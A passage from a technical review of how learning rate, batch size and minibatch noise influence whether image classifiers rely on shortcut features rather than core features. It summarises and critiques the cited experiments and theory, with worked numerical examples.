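Part of that gap is unrelated to the patch, since large rates also work better on ordinary CIFAR-10. The last two columns allow for this. A small-rate network should reach about 65% if it learns about objects only from the 10,000 images without a patch, and about 83% if it learns from all the photographs. Its actual accuracy is roughly a quarter of the way from 65% to 83%. For the large-rate network, the corresponding figures are 76% and 90%, and its accuracy is more than four fifths of the way between them.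 This is good evidence that the small-rate network made little use of the photographs with a patch.

However, the experiment only removes the patch at test time, as a suppression test would. The large-rate network also memorised the patch eventually, and it scored nearly 8 points higher when patches were present. No test image combined a photograph of one class with the patch of another, so we don't know which cue the network would have followed when the two conflicted.

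The researchers also had to tune the patch's strength by hand so that the two networks did not both ignore it or both overfit to it. The experiment therefore shows that the learning rate can reverse the order of learning, but not how often this happens with shortcuts that nobody designed for the purpose.

### Noise in place of a large rate

A larger learning rate means longer steps as well as more noise. To separate the two, Li, Wei and Ma kept the rate small and added Gaussian noise to the values entering each layer of ReLUs. In the patch experiment, they reduced this noise to almost nothing after epoch 30. The network learned in the same order as the large-rate network, memorising the patch only after the noise had fallen. Adding the noise raised accuracy on clean images from 69.9% to 81.4%, closing about two thirds of the gap to the large-rate network.

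On ordinary CIFAR-10, the noise raised a network's accuracy from 84.93% to 89.65% when the initial learning rate was 0.01. The large-rate network reached 90.41%. The gain comes from a single run with a tuned noise level.

These results show that noise can delay memorisation without long steps, but not that a large learning rate has its effect through noise. Noise added before a ReLU switches neurons on or off directly, whereas SGD noise acts on the weights. Injected noise might also improve accuracy for general reasons, as data augmentation does. A more direct test would vary the batch size at a fixed learning rate, which the study did not do.

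The theory makes a similar substitution, replacing minibatch sampling with Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, added to each gradient. Real minibatch noise is uneven, and it vanishes at weights that fit every training image exactly. In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 with large batches and tried to recover the better accuracy of small ones. Gaussian noise, even at its best strength, improved accuracy by only about 2%. Randomly changing the labels, which produces noise that depends on the weights as minibatch noise does, improved it by about 15% and matched small-batch training. A proof about Gaussian noise may therefore not account for much of what minibatches do.

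### Which shortcuts the theory covers

The memorable pattern is the more complex of the two cues by Shah and colleagues' measure of simplicity, because separating its three directions takes two thresholds instead of one. A network trained with a small learning rate thus learns the more complex cue first, the opposite of what simplicity bias would suggest. In Shah and colleagues' data, the simple coordinate was also easy to learn from few examples, so their experiments don't show which cue a network learns first when one is simple and the other is memorable.

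This limits what the theory implies about shortcuts. A small mark that looks nearly the same in every image, such as a watermark or a scanner's label, may resemble the memorable pattern. But the colour of a digit in Coloured MNIST is simple and consistent, and the theory gives no reason for a large learning rate to delay learning it. If the shortcut is simple but variable, and the core feature is consistent but needs a complicated rule, the theory even predicts that a network trained at a large rate will learn the shortcut first.

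The planted patch also never indicates the wrong class. In Waterbirds, the background does so in the minority images, and these images generate large gradients against the shortcut. Li, Wei and Ma's argument does not cover such images.

### Later tests of pattern order

*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested the order of learning on a different artificial dataset. Each of its ten classes has 10 simple patterns and 100 complex ones, so "complex" here means there is more to learn. Half of the examples contain only a simple pattern and the other half only a complex one. A WideResNet learned the simple patterns quickly at a large learning rate. After the rate dropped, most of the further gain in accuracy came from the complex patterns.

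But a small constant rate gave about the same final accuracy. The large initial rate helped only when 10% of the data was noise, because the small-rate network memorised the noise and did worse on the complex patterns. This is still consistent with Li, Wei and Ma's account. No example in this dataset contains two useful patterns, so learning one early cannot remove the need to learn another from the same image. The order of learning matters when the same examples contain several useful patterns, or when early memorisation interferes with later learning.

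You and colleagues also examined a ResNet-50 at three points in ImageNet training, the first two just before a drop in the learning rate and the last at the end. ImageNet accuracy rose from 54.0% to 69.3% and then to 75.9%. They froze each version and trained a new classifier on its features. Accuracy on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, rose from 74.1% to 82.0%, but accuracy on sketches stayed at about 64%. Features learned at the lower rates may capture details of photographs that sketches lack. However, the experiment does not show what those features are, and the later versions had also trained for longer.

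*Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (Sadrtdinov, Kodryan et al., 2024) found that training behaves in several different ways within the range of learning rates considered "large". Its main experiments held the overall size of the weights fixed, so that a given learning rate had the same effect throughout training. The best initial rates were in a narrow band just above the rate at which training stops settling into a minimum. Starting above this band gave worse results if the rate then dropped in a single step, but lowering it gradually through the band could fix this.

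They also built data with 16 features, each sufficient to determine the label, and tested the network on examples in which only one feature was informative. At small learning rates the network used all 16 about equally but none reliably, while in the best band it concentrated on a few. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) reports a similar narrowing in DenseNets, another family of image classifiers. It also reports that early and middle layers stayed close to their random starting weights when the learning rate was small.

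On CIFAR-10, Sadrtdinov and colleagues filtered the test images so that only coarse, medium or fine detail remained. Networks trained in the best band of learning rates did best on medium detail, while those trained at small rates performed more evenly across the three. They see this as evidence against the assumption that large rates must favour patterns that are easy to fit but generalise poorly. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because nobody has shown that medium detail is harder to fit in Li, Wei and Ma's sense, and the filtered images measure what a network uses after a phase of training, not what it learned first. Sadrtdinov and colleagues leave shortcuts to future research, but a network that concentrates on a few features could do worse if one of them is a shortcut.

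Large learning rates can sometimes lead to memorisation. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) gives an example in which a network learns to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 127. The training set held 20% of all possible pairs, and the optimiser was Adam, which adjusts the step length for each weight. Rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to solutions that worked on new pairs, while a rate of 0.005 led to memorisation. The paper proposes that both kinds of solution are stable in this case, and that large steps carry the network away from the general one.

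### Changing the order without SGD noise

You et al. trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and found that lowering the learning rate η brought almost no benefit. This does not show that a large rate helps only through SGD noise, because their full-batch runs could not use a large rate. Gradient descent is unstable in any direction where the curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η, and the highest curvature they measured was about 200, which puts the limit near η = 0.01. Training diverged when they raised the rate moderately.

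Nakkiran (2020), in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, gives an example in which a large rate reverses the order of learning without any noise. A linear model has to learn two numbers, and its errors in them are a and b. Both matter equally in testing, so the test loss is a²/2 + b²/2. The training set happens to contain two examples that depend on the first number and one that depends on the second, which gives a training loss of

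(2/3)a² + (1/3)b²

Gradient descent with a very small learning rate reduces a twice as fast as b. If training stops at a small loss ε, nearly all the remaining error is in b, and the test loss is 1.5ε. At a rate of 1.5, each step multiplies a by 1 − 1.5 × 4/3 = −1, which only changes its sign, and b by 1 − 1.5 × 2/3 = 0, which removes it in one step. Lowering the rate then reduces a. When the training loss reaches ε, the test loss is 0.75ε, half of what it is when the rate is very small throughout.

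Li, Wei and Ma had described the non-convex loss of neural networks as crucial for the effect of learning order. Nakkiran's loss is bowl-shaped with one minimum, so the order affects the final result only because training stops early. The example does not refute their mechanism, and both may well operate in real networks. *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods* (2022) also finds a benefit from large learning rates with plain gradient descent, in another family of models with bowl-shaped losses.

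Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, study a setting closer to the shortcut problem. Every example in their model contains a weak feature, which they compare to an object's shape, and most also contain a feature at least 100 times stronger, which they compare to the background. They prove that a small network trained with squared error at a small learning rate learns the strong feature and makes almost no progress on the weak one. At a suitably large rate, the predictions keep swinging above and below the correct value, and the network gradually learns the weak feature too.

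A simplified case shows why the swings do not cancel. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the network's output is w², where w is its weight on the strong feature. Each step changes w in proportion to (1 − w²)w. At a certain large learning rate, w alternates between 1.10 and 0.854. The two changes in w are equal and opposite, because 0.21 × 1.10 and 0.27 × 0.854 are both about 0.23. But the output is 0.21 too high at one step and 0.27 too low at the next, so it is too low on average, and this pushes up the weight on the weak feature. The push is small but continues as long as the swings do.

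The mechanism works even with a single training example, so it doesn't depend on SGD noise. It also differs from Li, Wei and Ma's account, because the network trained at a large learning rate starts using the strong feature early and still learns the weak one. The proof assumes that the swings remain substantial, and, as with the planted patch, the strong feature never indicates the wrong label.

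### Whether the order of learning lasts

Learning the core feature first does not permanently protect a network from shortcuts. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and then added a fixed patch to the training images of one class. The training loss kept falling, but accuracy on clean test images of that class declined. In Li, Wei and Ma's experiment, the large-rate network also still had a patch to learn after it had learned to recognise objects, but it kept most of its accuracy on clean images, probably because a fifth of its training images, spread over all the classes, had no patch. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the learning rate, so it is unclear whether a different rate would have slowed the decline.

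A poor start can also be reversed. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes networks that first memorised their training data. Raising the effective learning rate again (the step length relative to the size of the weights) replaced the memorising features with ones that worked on new data. High rates sometimes made training unstable, particularly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error.

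When the shortcut is wrong for some images, networks may not learn the cues in a fixed order. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, for example, the network starts learning both cues at once. Barsbey and colleagues examined individual neurons in a network training on Coloured MNIST at a high learning rate of 0.1. A neuron's use of colour grew for a while, and then a single large gradient update sharply reduced it. They attribute these drops to minority images that the network had misclassified.

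## How minibatch noise penalises a shortcut solution

When a network relies on a shortcut, majority and minority images pull its weights in opposite directions. Full-batch gradient descent uses only the average of these pulls. A small batch may contain several minority images or none, so its gradient can differ a lot from that average. Smith and colleagues' analysis implies that SGD drifts, on average, towards weights where minibatch gradients are small. If shortcut solutions have unusually large minibatch gradients, SGD should drift away from them, and more strongly when batches are small.

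### Why finite steps change the loss

If the learning rate were infinitely small, gradient descent would follow a smooth downhill path called gradient flow. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated how full-batch gradient descent departs from this path when its steps have a finite length.

Let L be the training loss, ∇L its gradient and H the matrix of its second derivatives. One step of gradient descent leads from w to w − η∇L. Gradient flow over the same stretch ends at about

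w − η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L

because the gradient changes along the way. Now look for a modified loss, L + ηR, whose flow ends where the gradient descent step ends. The extra term contributes −η²∇R, which cancels the discrepancy if ∇R = ½H∇L. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so R must be ¼‖∇L‖², and the modified loss is

L_GD = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

A loss with a single weight, L = ½w², shows how good the approximation is. At a learning rate of 0.2, one step of gradient descent multiplies w by 0.8. Gradient flow on the original loss multiplies it by 0.819, and flow on the modified loss by 0.803.

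The extra term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every minimum of the original loss, local or global, is also a minimum of the modified loss. The penalty therefore does not help training escape a local minimum, but it can affect which minimum training reaches. Barrett and Dherin fit a model with two weights, a and b, that outputs abx. Every pair with the right product fits the data perfectly. During training, the penalty is proportional to the loss times a² + b², so larger learning rates lead to solutions with smaller weights.

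Barrett and Dherin also added the penalty to the loss explicitly, which separates its effect from other effects of a large learning rate. The explicit penalty raised the test accuracy of a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

### The extra term in SGD

Smith and colleagues extended the calculation to SGD that shuffles the images and uses each once per epoch. Suppose an epoch has m batches, with losses L₁, …, L_m. If batch k comes before batch j, the step on batch k has already moved the weights by −η∇L_k, which changes the step on batch j by η²Hⱼ∇L_k. Batch k comes before batch j in half of all possible orders, so on average each ordered pair of different batches contributes (η²/2)Hⱼ∇L_k.

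Gradient flow on the full loss has the same terms, plus one for each batch paired with itself, (η²/2)Hⱼ∇Lⱼ. SGD lacks these terms because a batch cannot come before itself. Their absence has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss:

L_SGD = L + (η/4) · (1/m) · Σₖ‖∇Lₖ‖²

The average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the penalty splits into two parts:

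L_SGD = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4)V

Here V is the average squared distance between a minibatch gradient and the full gradient. The first part is the full-batch penalty, and the second is a variance penalty that exists only because batches differ. For batches much smaller than the training set, V is about σ²/b, where σ² is now the variance of the single-image gradients summed over all the weights. The variance penalty is then about ησ²/(4b), so it is proportional to the ratio of learning rate to batch size. It vanishes when one batch holds the whole training set.

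The derivation drops third-order terms, so it is accurate only if the weights move little over an entire epoch. The approximation is least reliable for small batches, where the variance penalty is largest, because each epoch then has many steps.

### The penalty on a shortcut

Consider a classifier with one weight, on a shortcut of size 2 that points to the wrong class in 5% of the images. The weight that minimises the cross-entropy loss gives majority images a margin of 2.94 and minority images a margin of −2.94. At these margins, each majority image pushes the weight up by 0.1 and each minority image pushes it down by 1.9. The average push is

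0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1.9 = 0

so full-batch gradient descent stops here and its penalty is zero. The variance across images is

0.95 × 0.1² + 0.05 × 1.9² = 0.19

With batches of 8, the variance of the minibatch gradient is 0.19/8, or about 0.024. About two thirds of these batches contain no minority image and push the weight up by 0.1, while a batch with one minority image pushes it down by 0.15. With batches of 256, which contain about 13 minority images on average, the pushes nearly cancel within each batch and the variance is 0.0007.

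A solution that gives both groups large positive margins has near-zero gradients on every image, so its penalty from minibatch noise is almost zero at any batch size.

At a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 8, the penalty in this example is only 0.0006, while the loss is about 0.2. The penalty may matter more in a real network, where the variances of millions of weights add up, but the one-weight example cannot show that.

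### Adding a core feature

The four-point model also includes a core feature. *On the Potential of the Four-Point Model* (2025) describes it as a widely used tool for analysing shortcuts, and finds that it can explain why networks learn the core feature faster with small batches. In a common version, each input has two numbers. The first is the core feature, which equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is a shortcut of size B, whose sign matches the label except in a minority share ρ of the images. This gives four possible inputs, hence the name.

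Let a be the core feature's contribution to the margin and u the shortcut's, so that majority images have a margin of a + u and minority images a − u. The calculation is simplest with the exponential loss, exp(−margin), which is close to the cross-entropy loss when margins are large. The variance of the minibatch gradients is then

V = (4ρ(1 − ρ)/b) · e^(−2a) · (sinh²u + B² cosh²u)

The last factor is smallest at u = 0, so the variance penalty favours ignoring the shortcut. The factor e^(−2a) shrinks as the core contribution grows, so the penalty also favours using the core feature.

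The full-batch penalty affects the shortcut differently. For any fixed a, it is smallest where the pushes from the two groups cancel. With a 5% minority, this happens at u = 1.47, which also minimises the original loss. A classifier that uses the shortcut less than this, because it is early in training or weight decay keeps its weights small, therefore gets an additional push towards the shortcut.

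Batch size determines the direction in which the total penalty, the sum of the two parts, pushes the shortcut contribution u. The table gives the value of u that minimises this penalty for a 5% minority and a very large training set.

| Batch size | 1 | 8 | 32 | 256 | Full batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut contribution with the smallest penalty | 0.74 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.45 | 1.47 |

These values do not depend on the learning rate, the size of the shortcut or the core contribution. The penalty pushes a classifier with u = 1.3 to use the shortcut less with batches of 8, but more with batches of 256. It reduces reliance on the shortcut only up to a maximum batch size, which depends on how much the classifier already relies on the shortcut. For a classifier with u = 1, that maximum is three.

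The penalty has only a weak effect in this model. With a shortcut of size 5, a learning rate of 0.01, no core contribution yet and batches of 8, it moves the best value of u from 1.47 to about 1.44. It also strengthens the push on the core weight by about 4%, compared with 0.2% for full-batch training. Larger learning rates increase both effects, but full-batch gradient descent becomes unstable at a rate of about 0.18, and the approximation fails at rates well below that.

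The effect on the shortcut is also temporary. As a grows, the factor e^(−2a) removes the variance penalty and the best value of u returns to 1.47. By then the core feature outweighs the shortcut, so the classifier gets minority images right whatever the batch size. In the four-point model, small batches therefore change only how soon this happens.

### The theory and experiments of Mirzaie and colleagues

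Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, use this mechanism to explain why moderately large learning rates often make networks more robust to shortcuts. They identify batch size as a second factor, and prove for linear models that SGD suppresses dependence on the shortcut. Full-batch gradient descent lacks this benefit and may increase reliance on the shortcut, which fits the two opposite pushes in the four-point model.

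They also report that the effect extends to deep networks on several benchmarks, and that robustness improves without losing accuracy. *The Silent Helper* (2025) similarly finds that a higher learning rate or a smaller batch improves worst-group accuracy on various datasets. It concludes that the improvement is specific to shortcuts and not just a by-product of better overall accuracy.

Differences in the number of training steps can also produce an association between small batches and high worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, an epoch takes 600 steps with batches of 8 and 19 steps with batches of 256, and Sagawa and colleagues' network did far better on the worst group after longer training. If two runs last the same number of epochs, the small-batch run may do better just because it takes more steps. If they last the same number of steps, the large-batch run processes each image many more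 times, which gives it more opportunity to memorise the exceptions.

The predicted effect of batch size also depends on how the learning rate is chosen. If an experimenter raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, the variance penalty stays the same, and the theory predicts little difference between batch sizes. If the experimenter instead tunes the learning rate for each batch size, the theory predicts a difference only where instability prevents larger batches from using a proportionally higher rate. Comparing runs with different batch sizes but the same ratio of learning rate to batch size would therefore test the theory more sharply than varying the batch size alone.

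An even more direct test would add the variance penalty to full-batch training, as Barrett and Dherin did with the squared gradient. If the penalty is the cause, adding it should raise worst-group accuracy even without random batches.

### Shortcuts with memorised exceptions

A classifier in the four-point model cannot memorise individual images, but real networks can label minority images correctly by memorising them, as in the max-margin account of Puli and colleagues. Once such a network has fitted every training image with a large margin, its gradients are close to zero on all of them, so the variance penalty is also close to zero, even if the network depends heavily on the shortcut.

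Sagawa and colleagues' network was probably close to this state at the end of training on Waterbirds. Its penalty would then have been almost the same as that of a network that recognises birds on any background.

So the penalty can reduce reliance on a shortcut in such networks only if it acts earlier, while the minority images still have large gradients. The network can then lower the penalty either by learning the core feature or by memorising the minority images faster, and the modified loss does not by itself favour learning the core feature. Which one happens probably depends on how many minority images there are and how easily the network can identify each of them, as it does in Puli and colleagues' linear model.

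### An evolutionary game between images

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, by Li and colleagues, finds the same contrast between full-batch and minibatch training by a very different method. It treats each training image as a player in a game with two strategies, core and shortcut. An image's strategy depends on whether it mainly trains a part of the network that detects the core feature or a part that detects the shortcut. The payoff is how much an update lowers the image's own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread from one epoch to the next, and a few images switch at random.

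The payoffs depend on how much training has strengthened the core part (w₁) and the shortcut part (w₂), and on a number γ between 0 and 1 that measures interference between them. An image with the core strategy has a remaining error of 1 + γw₂ − w₁, and one with the shortcut strategy has a remaining error of 1 − w₂ − γw₁. If the update trains the part of the network that matches the image's strategy, the payoff equals the remaining error. If it trains the other part, the payoff is the remaining error multiplied by −γ for the core strategy and by γ for the shortcut strategy.

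For a network that has learned the shortcut first (γ = 0.5, w₁ = 0.1, w₂ = 0.4), the payoffs are as follows.

| | Update trains the core part | Update trains the shortcut part |
|---|---|---|
| Image with the core strategy | 1.10 | −0.55 |
| Image with the shortcut strategy | 0.28 | 0.55 |

Each image would receive 1.10 instead of 0.55 if they all used the core strategy. But an image that uses it while most others use the shortcut loses 0.55. In full-batch training, every update mixes the contributions of all the images, so the core strategy yields more only if over 57% of them already use it. Li and colleagues prove that the population then ends up using the shortcut, from any starting point.

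The theorem requires that the shortcut part is not too far ahead of the core part. If it is far enough ahead, there is little left to gain on the shortcut images, and the core strategy no longer needs a majority. The printed condition limits the core part's lead instead, but the proof uses and needs a limit on the shortcut part's lead.

Minibatches change the result because an image's payoff depends on the others in its batch. A few images with the core strategy can land in the same batch, train the core part together and receive a high payoff, even if the rest of the population uses the shortcut. Images with the shortcut strategy gain no comparable advantage from landing in the same batch when most images use the core strategy. Li and colleagues prove that, for a large enough training set, the population ends up with the core strategy, provided that it has the higher payoff when everyone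 uses it. The example above meets the conditions of both theorems.

The theorem is weak evidence that the mechanism operates in practice, because it describes the outcome after unlimited time, which may be far longer than any real training run. In the example, a small group of core images in batches of 8 does better than the rest only if at least six of them share a batch. With 50,000 training images, the chance that six given images share a batch in a given epoch is about 8 in 10²¹. One such batch would not be enough, because the model changes the number of core images by only about one per epoch.

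### Noise in the images and noise in training

Li and colleagues also use the game to compare SGD noise with noise in the images. In a continuous version of the model, w₁ and w₂ grow at a rate that falls over time as exp(−τt). Here τ represents noise in the data, on the assumption that a network learns less about the real features as it memorises more noise. A second parameter, σ, sets the strength of random changes in the share of images that use the core strategy.

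They prove that, under certain conditions, more data noise leaves the shortcut with a larger final lead, while more SGD noise reduces its expected lead. The first result arises because, if the shortcut part starts ahead, a large τ ends the useful learning before the core part can catch up. In their simulations, which started with w₁ = 0.02 and w₂ = 0.4, the core part overtook the shortcut part at τ = 0.3 but not at τ = 0.8.

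The second result depends on how the model handles the limits on the core strategy's share. The share cannot fall below zero, so once it is near zero, random changes can only raise it. In the simulations, the share went to zero at σ = 0.1, while at σ = 0.4 the core strategy gradually took over. The same random changes would lower the share if it were near 100%, so this part of the theory shows that noise can move a network away from the shortcut, but not that noise itself is biased towards core features.

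Another of their theorems suggests why noise in the data might hide the core feature first. It concerns the matrix of similarities between training images, in which each feature appears as a pattern with some strength β. Random noise of strength s is then added to the matrix. If β is greater than s, the squared overlap between the original pattern and the one recovered from the noisy matrix is

1 − s²/β²

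and if β is less than s, the overlap is practically zero. Suppose that the shortcut has strength 2 and the core feature strength 1. With s = 0.5 the overlaps are 0.94 and 0.75, and with s = 0.9 they are 0.80 and 0.19. The noise therefore removes most of the core pattern while leaving the shortcut largely intact.

The experiments used two-class Coloured MNIST, with colour matching the label in 90% of the training images. Colour accounted for 25% of the variance between images and digit class for 17%, so colour was the stronger pattern. Adding noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, and reducing the batch size lowered it.

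In a closer comparison, they trained one network with full batches and another with batches of 128, both to 100% training accuracy. After full-batch training, the gradients of the individual images grouped mainly by colour; after minibatch training, they grouped mainly by digit class. Test accuracy was 97.1% with full batches and 98.1% with minibatches. The test images had the same mix of colours as the training images, so these accuracies are a poor measure of how much each network relied on the shortcut. Even if every error fell in the minority group, the full-batch network would have classified about 71% of that group correctly and the minibatch network about 81%, so both had learned a good deal about the digits.

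Li and colleagues also checked whether the network has separate parts for the two features. They froze all but the last layer of a trained network, then retrained that layer once for digits and once for colours, penalising the size of the new weights. The digit version used three of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, and the colour version used one other. This supports their assumption of separate parts, though the penalty favours solutions that use few neurons.

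The harmful effect of image noise seems to contradict the ImageNet experiments of Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, in which adding noise to the training images made networks rely more on shape. Noise probably hides whichever cue is more fragile. The colour of a digit covers many pixels, so a network can average the noise away; with a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel, the average over 100 pixels has an error of only 0.05. In photographs, texture is more fragile than shape because it consists of fine detail. The effect of noise also depends on whether each image keeps the same noise throughout training, since a network cannot memorise noise that is new every time.

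### How the two accounts differ

In the modified loss, SGD noise produces a systematic drift that appears in the average over many runs and whose size follows from the gradients, whereas in the game it produces chance groupings or random changes that allow the core strategy to spread. Smith and colleagues ran an experiment that took several steps on each minibatch. Their results favour systematic drift as the cause of better test accuracy, but they did not measure reliance on shortcuts.

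Their assumptions also differ. The modified loss is valid only for small enough steps and a limited stretch of training. It applies to any smooth model, but the predictions about shortcuts come from linear models. The game assumes squared error, two separate parts of the network that already exist early in training, and images that each use one of exactly two strategies with equal strength. It also treats batches as random samples of "effective" images, weighted by the size of their errors, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is only an approximation to real minibatches.

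Comparing shuffled batches with batches drawn independently from the training set could help to separate the accounts. Independent draws allow the same image to appear in consecutive batches, and they remove the variance penalty from the average path at second order, leaving only the full-batch penalty. Chance groupings occur with both methods, so a benefit that depended on shuffling would support the modified loss. The result would need careful interpretation, because independent draws also leave more random scatter in the weights, which can shift the average path over longer periods.

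### Fresh data and very large batches

The same reasoning applies when a network never sees an image twice. Each batch is then an independent draw from the population of possible images, so the average path again lacks the variance penalty at second order. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) compared small and large batches on repeated and fresh data, using a ResNet-18, a ConvNeXt and the language model GPT-2 small. Small batches gave better results when training passed over the same data repeatedly. With fresh data, SGD noise had no such advantage, and larger batches performed better if the extra computation was ignored. The experiments measured general performance, so the result does not settle whether noise affects shortcuts in particular.

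The XOR theorem of LaBonte and Muthukumar is compatible with the modified loss as well as with the game, partly because it assumes fresh data and very large batches. Under those conditions, the modified loss predicts almost no variance penalty on the shortcut. Their simulations use batches of 5,000. In the one-weight example, a batch of that size has a gradient variance of about 0.00004, roughly 600 times smaller than that of a batch of 8.

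## Large learning rates, and the conditions under which noise helps

In the theory of the variance penalty, raising the learning rate has the same effect as shrinking the batch, because only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters. But a higher learning rate also makes every step longer, whatever the batch size. Barsbey and colleagues, who ran the broadest experiments on learning rates and shortcuts, attribute the benefit of high rates to large steps inflating a network's scores, which in principle doesn't require SGD noise.

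### Accuracy across learning rates

They used eight datasets with a known shortcut, including Waterbirds, CelebA, ten-class Coloured MNIST and a ten-class version of the domino images (MNIST-CIFAR). In Double MNIST, the digit on the left determines the label and a brighter digit on the right usually matches it. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each class usually has its own kind of image corruption. The minority makes up 2.5% of the training images in Coloured MNIST and Double MNIST and usually 10% in the other artificial datasets. In the test sets for these datasets, the shortcut is independent of the label.

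Most runs used SGD with batches of 100, a constant learning rate and no weight decay. They stopped when the network classified every training image correctly, so the low-rate networks were not simply undertrained. The table gives each network's lowest and highest test accuracy (%) across the learning rates tried.

| | Fully connected | CNN | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
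| Coloured MNIST | 72.7–76.1 | 88.2–91.5 | 68.3–91.5 | 55.7–86.4 | 61.6–85.3 |
| Double MNIST | 69.3–72.5 | 84.0–94.6 | 85.4–95.6 | 42.0–95.7 | 43.1–96.1 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 35.2–35.4 | 24.5–41.7 | 26.2–47.5 | 23.3–34.4 | 24.9–33.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 46.9–51.9 | 43.6–48.5 | 35.2–47.8 | 36.3–45.5 | 37.8–47.2 |

The paper's charts show accuracy generally rising with the learning rate, though the supplement does not list the accuracy at each rate. On Double MNIST, changing only the learning rate changed a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 50 points.

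Barsbey and colleagues suggest that more expressive networks are more sensitive to the learning rate. On Coloured MNIST, results vary across learning rates by about 3 points for the fully connected network, 23 for the ResNet-18 and 31 for the ResNet-50. On MNIST-CIFAR, however, they vary by 21 points for the ResNet-18 and only 11 for the ResNet-50. The networks were also trained with different ranges of learning rates.

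The table leaves out higher rates because the researchers stopped raising the rate once any seed diverged or lost more than 25% in test accuracy. Their results therefore describe the benefit of the highest rates that still train reliably.

A high learning rate also does not eliminate reliance on shortcuts. On CelebA, a small vision transformer's worst-group accuracy rose only from 40.9% to 48.2% with a high rate, while Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% with ordinary training tuned for the worst group, though the two studies may have predicted different labels. In Shah and colleagues' artificial data, where the simple coordinate was wrong for 5% of the examples, tuning the learning rate did not help.

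Most of the effect seems to come early in training. In one experiment, researchers started training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.001 after a varying number of steps. Lowering it after 1,000 steps, which is two epochs with batches of 100, gave nearly the full benefit.

### Comparison with other settings

Barsbey and colleagues also varied six other settings of a ResNet-18, one at a time, including focal loss and sharpness-aware training. Focal loss multiplies the loss on each image by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class. With γ = 2, an image with p = 0.95 counts for 0.0025 of its normal loss and one with p = 0.05 for 0.90, so training concentrates on the images that the network gets wrong. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The table gives the highest test accuracy reached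 with each setting, in per cent.

| Setting varied | Coloured MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2 | 47.5 | 96.4 |
| Batch size | 90.3 | 46.2 | 96.6 |
| Momentum | 91.2 | 46.4 | 95.7 |
| Penalty on absolute weights (L1) | 90.3 | 46.1 | 95.9 |
| Penalty on squared weights (L2) | 89.7 | 47.1 | 97.1 |
| Focal loss | 91.8 | 40.4 | 95.9 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 91.0 | 34.1 | 95.8 |
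| High learning rate and L2 penalty | 94.3 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

If accuracy is the only goal, a high learning rate has little advantage over several alternatives. Differences of a few points may not mean much, because the lowest accuracies in two sets of runs with the same network on Coloured MNIST were 68.3% and 72.3%. Barsbey and colleagues claim more broadly that high rates reliably produce networks that are accurate and still work after pruning, which removes many of their neurons. On Coloured MNIST, the network trained with a high rate withstood pruning better than the one trained with small batches, though one trained with an L1 penalty did better still. The best accuracies came from combining a high rate with a penalty on the weights.

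The similar results for learning rate, batch size and momentum may have a common cause. Momentum adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to each step. Smith, Elsen and De (2020) explain in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that momentum m turns a learning rate η into an effective rate of η/(1 − m), and that the noise depends on this effective rate divided by the batch size. A momentum of 0.99, the highest value tried, therefore makes the effective rate 100 times the learning rate.

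Batch size is the most informative of the three because it changes the noise without changing the learning rate. The supplement apparently lists it as one divided by the number of images, with batches from 100 down to 3. The batch-size results suggest that noise can reduce reliance on a shortcut without a high learning rate. However, a ResNet also standardises its activations using averages over the batch, which are very noisy with three images, so smaller batches increased this noise as well as SGD noise.

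### Ordinary photographs

Large learning rates also improve accuracy on standard datasets such as CIFAR-10. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that this is partly because such datasets contain unlabelled shortcuts. To test this, they used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to the classifier's score. It multiplies the pixel's total change between a baseline image and the actual image by the average slope of the score with respect to that pixel along a straight path between the two.

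On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the maps for low-rate networks put more weight on backgrounds and on the object's colour and texture, while those for high-rate networks more often followed its contours. But the researchers chose images that more than three quarters of the high-rate networks but less than a quarter of the low-rate networks had classified correctly. A network that mislabels an image is likely to have a more unusual map, whatever cues it normally uses.

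They also computed two measures that do not rely on looking at selected maps: how widely the attribution is spread over the image, and the share that falls on the background, which a separate segmentation program identified. Both fell as the learning rate rose, and ImageNet gave similar results. The background share is the better measure because spread also depends on how much of the picture the object fills and cannot distinguish an object's texture from its outline.

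A more general weakness of attribution maps is that they show where the evidence is but not which cue it comes from. A bright patch on a cat's flank might reflect the fur, its colour or the edge of a leg. Pixels that match the baseline always get an attribution of zero, so with a black baseline, a black background never appears important. The maps are more convincing on Double MNIST because the two cues occupy different pixels.

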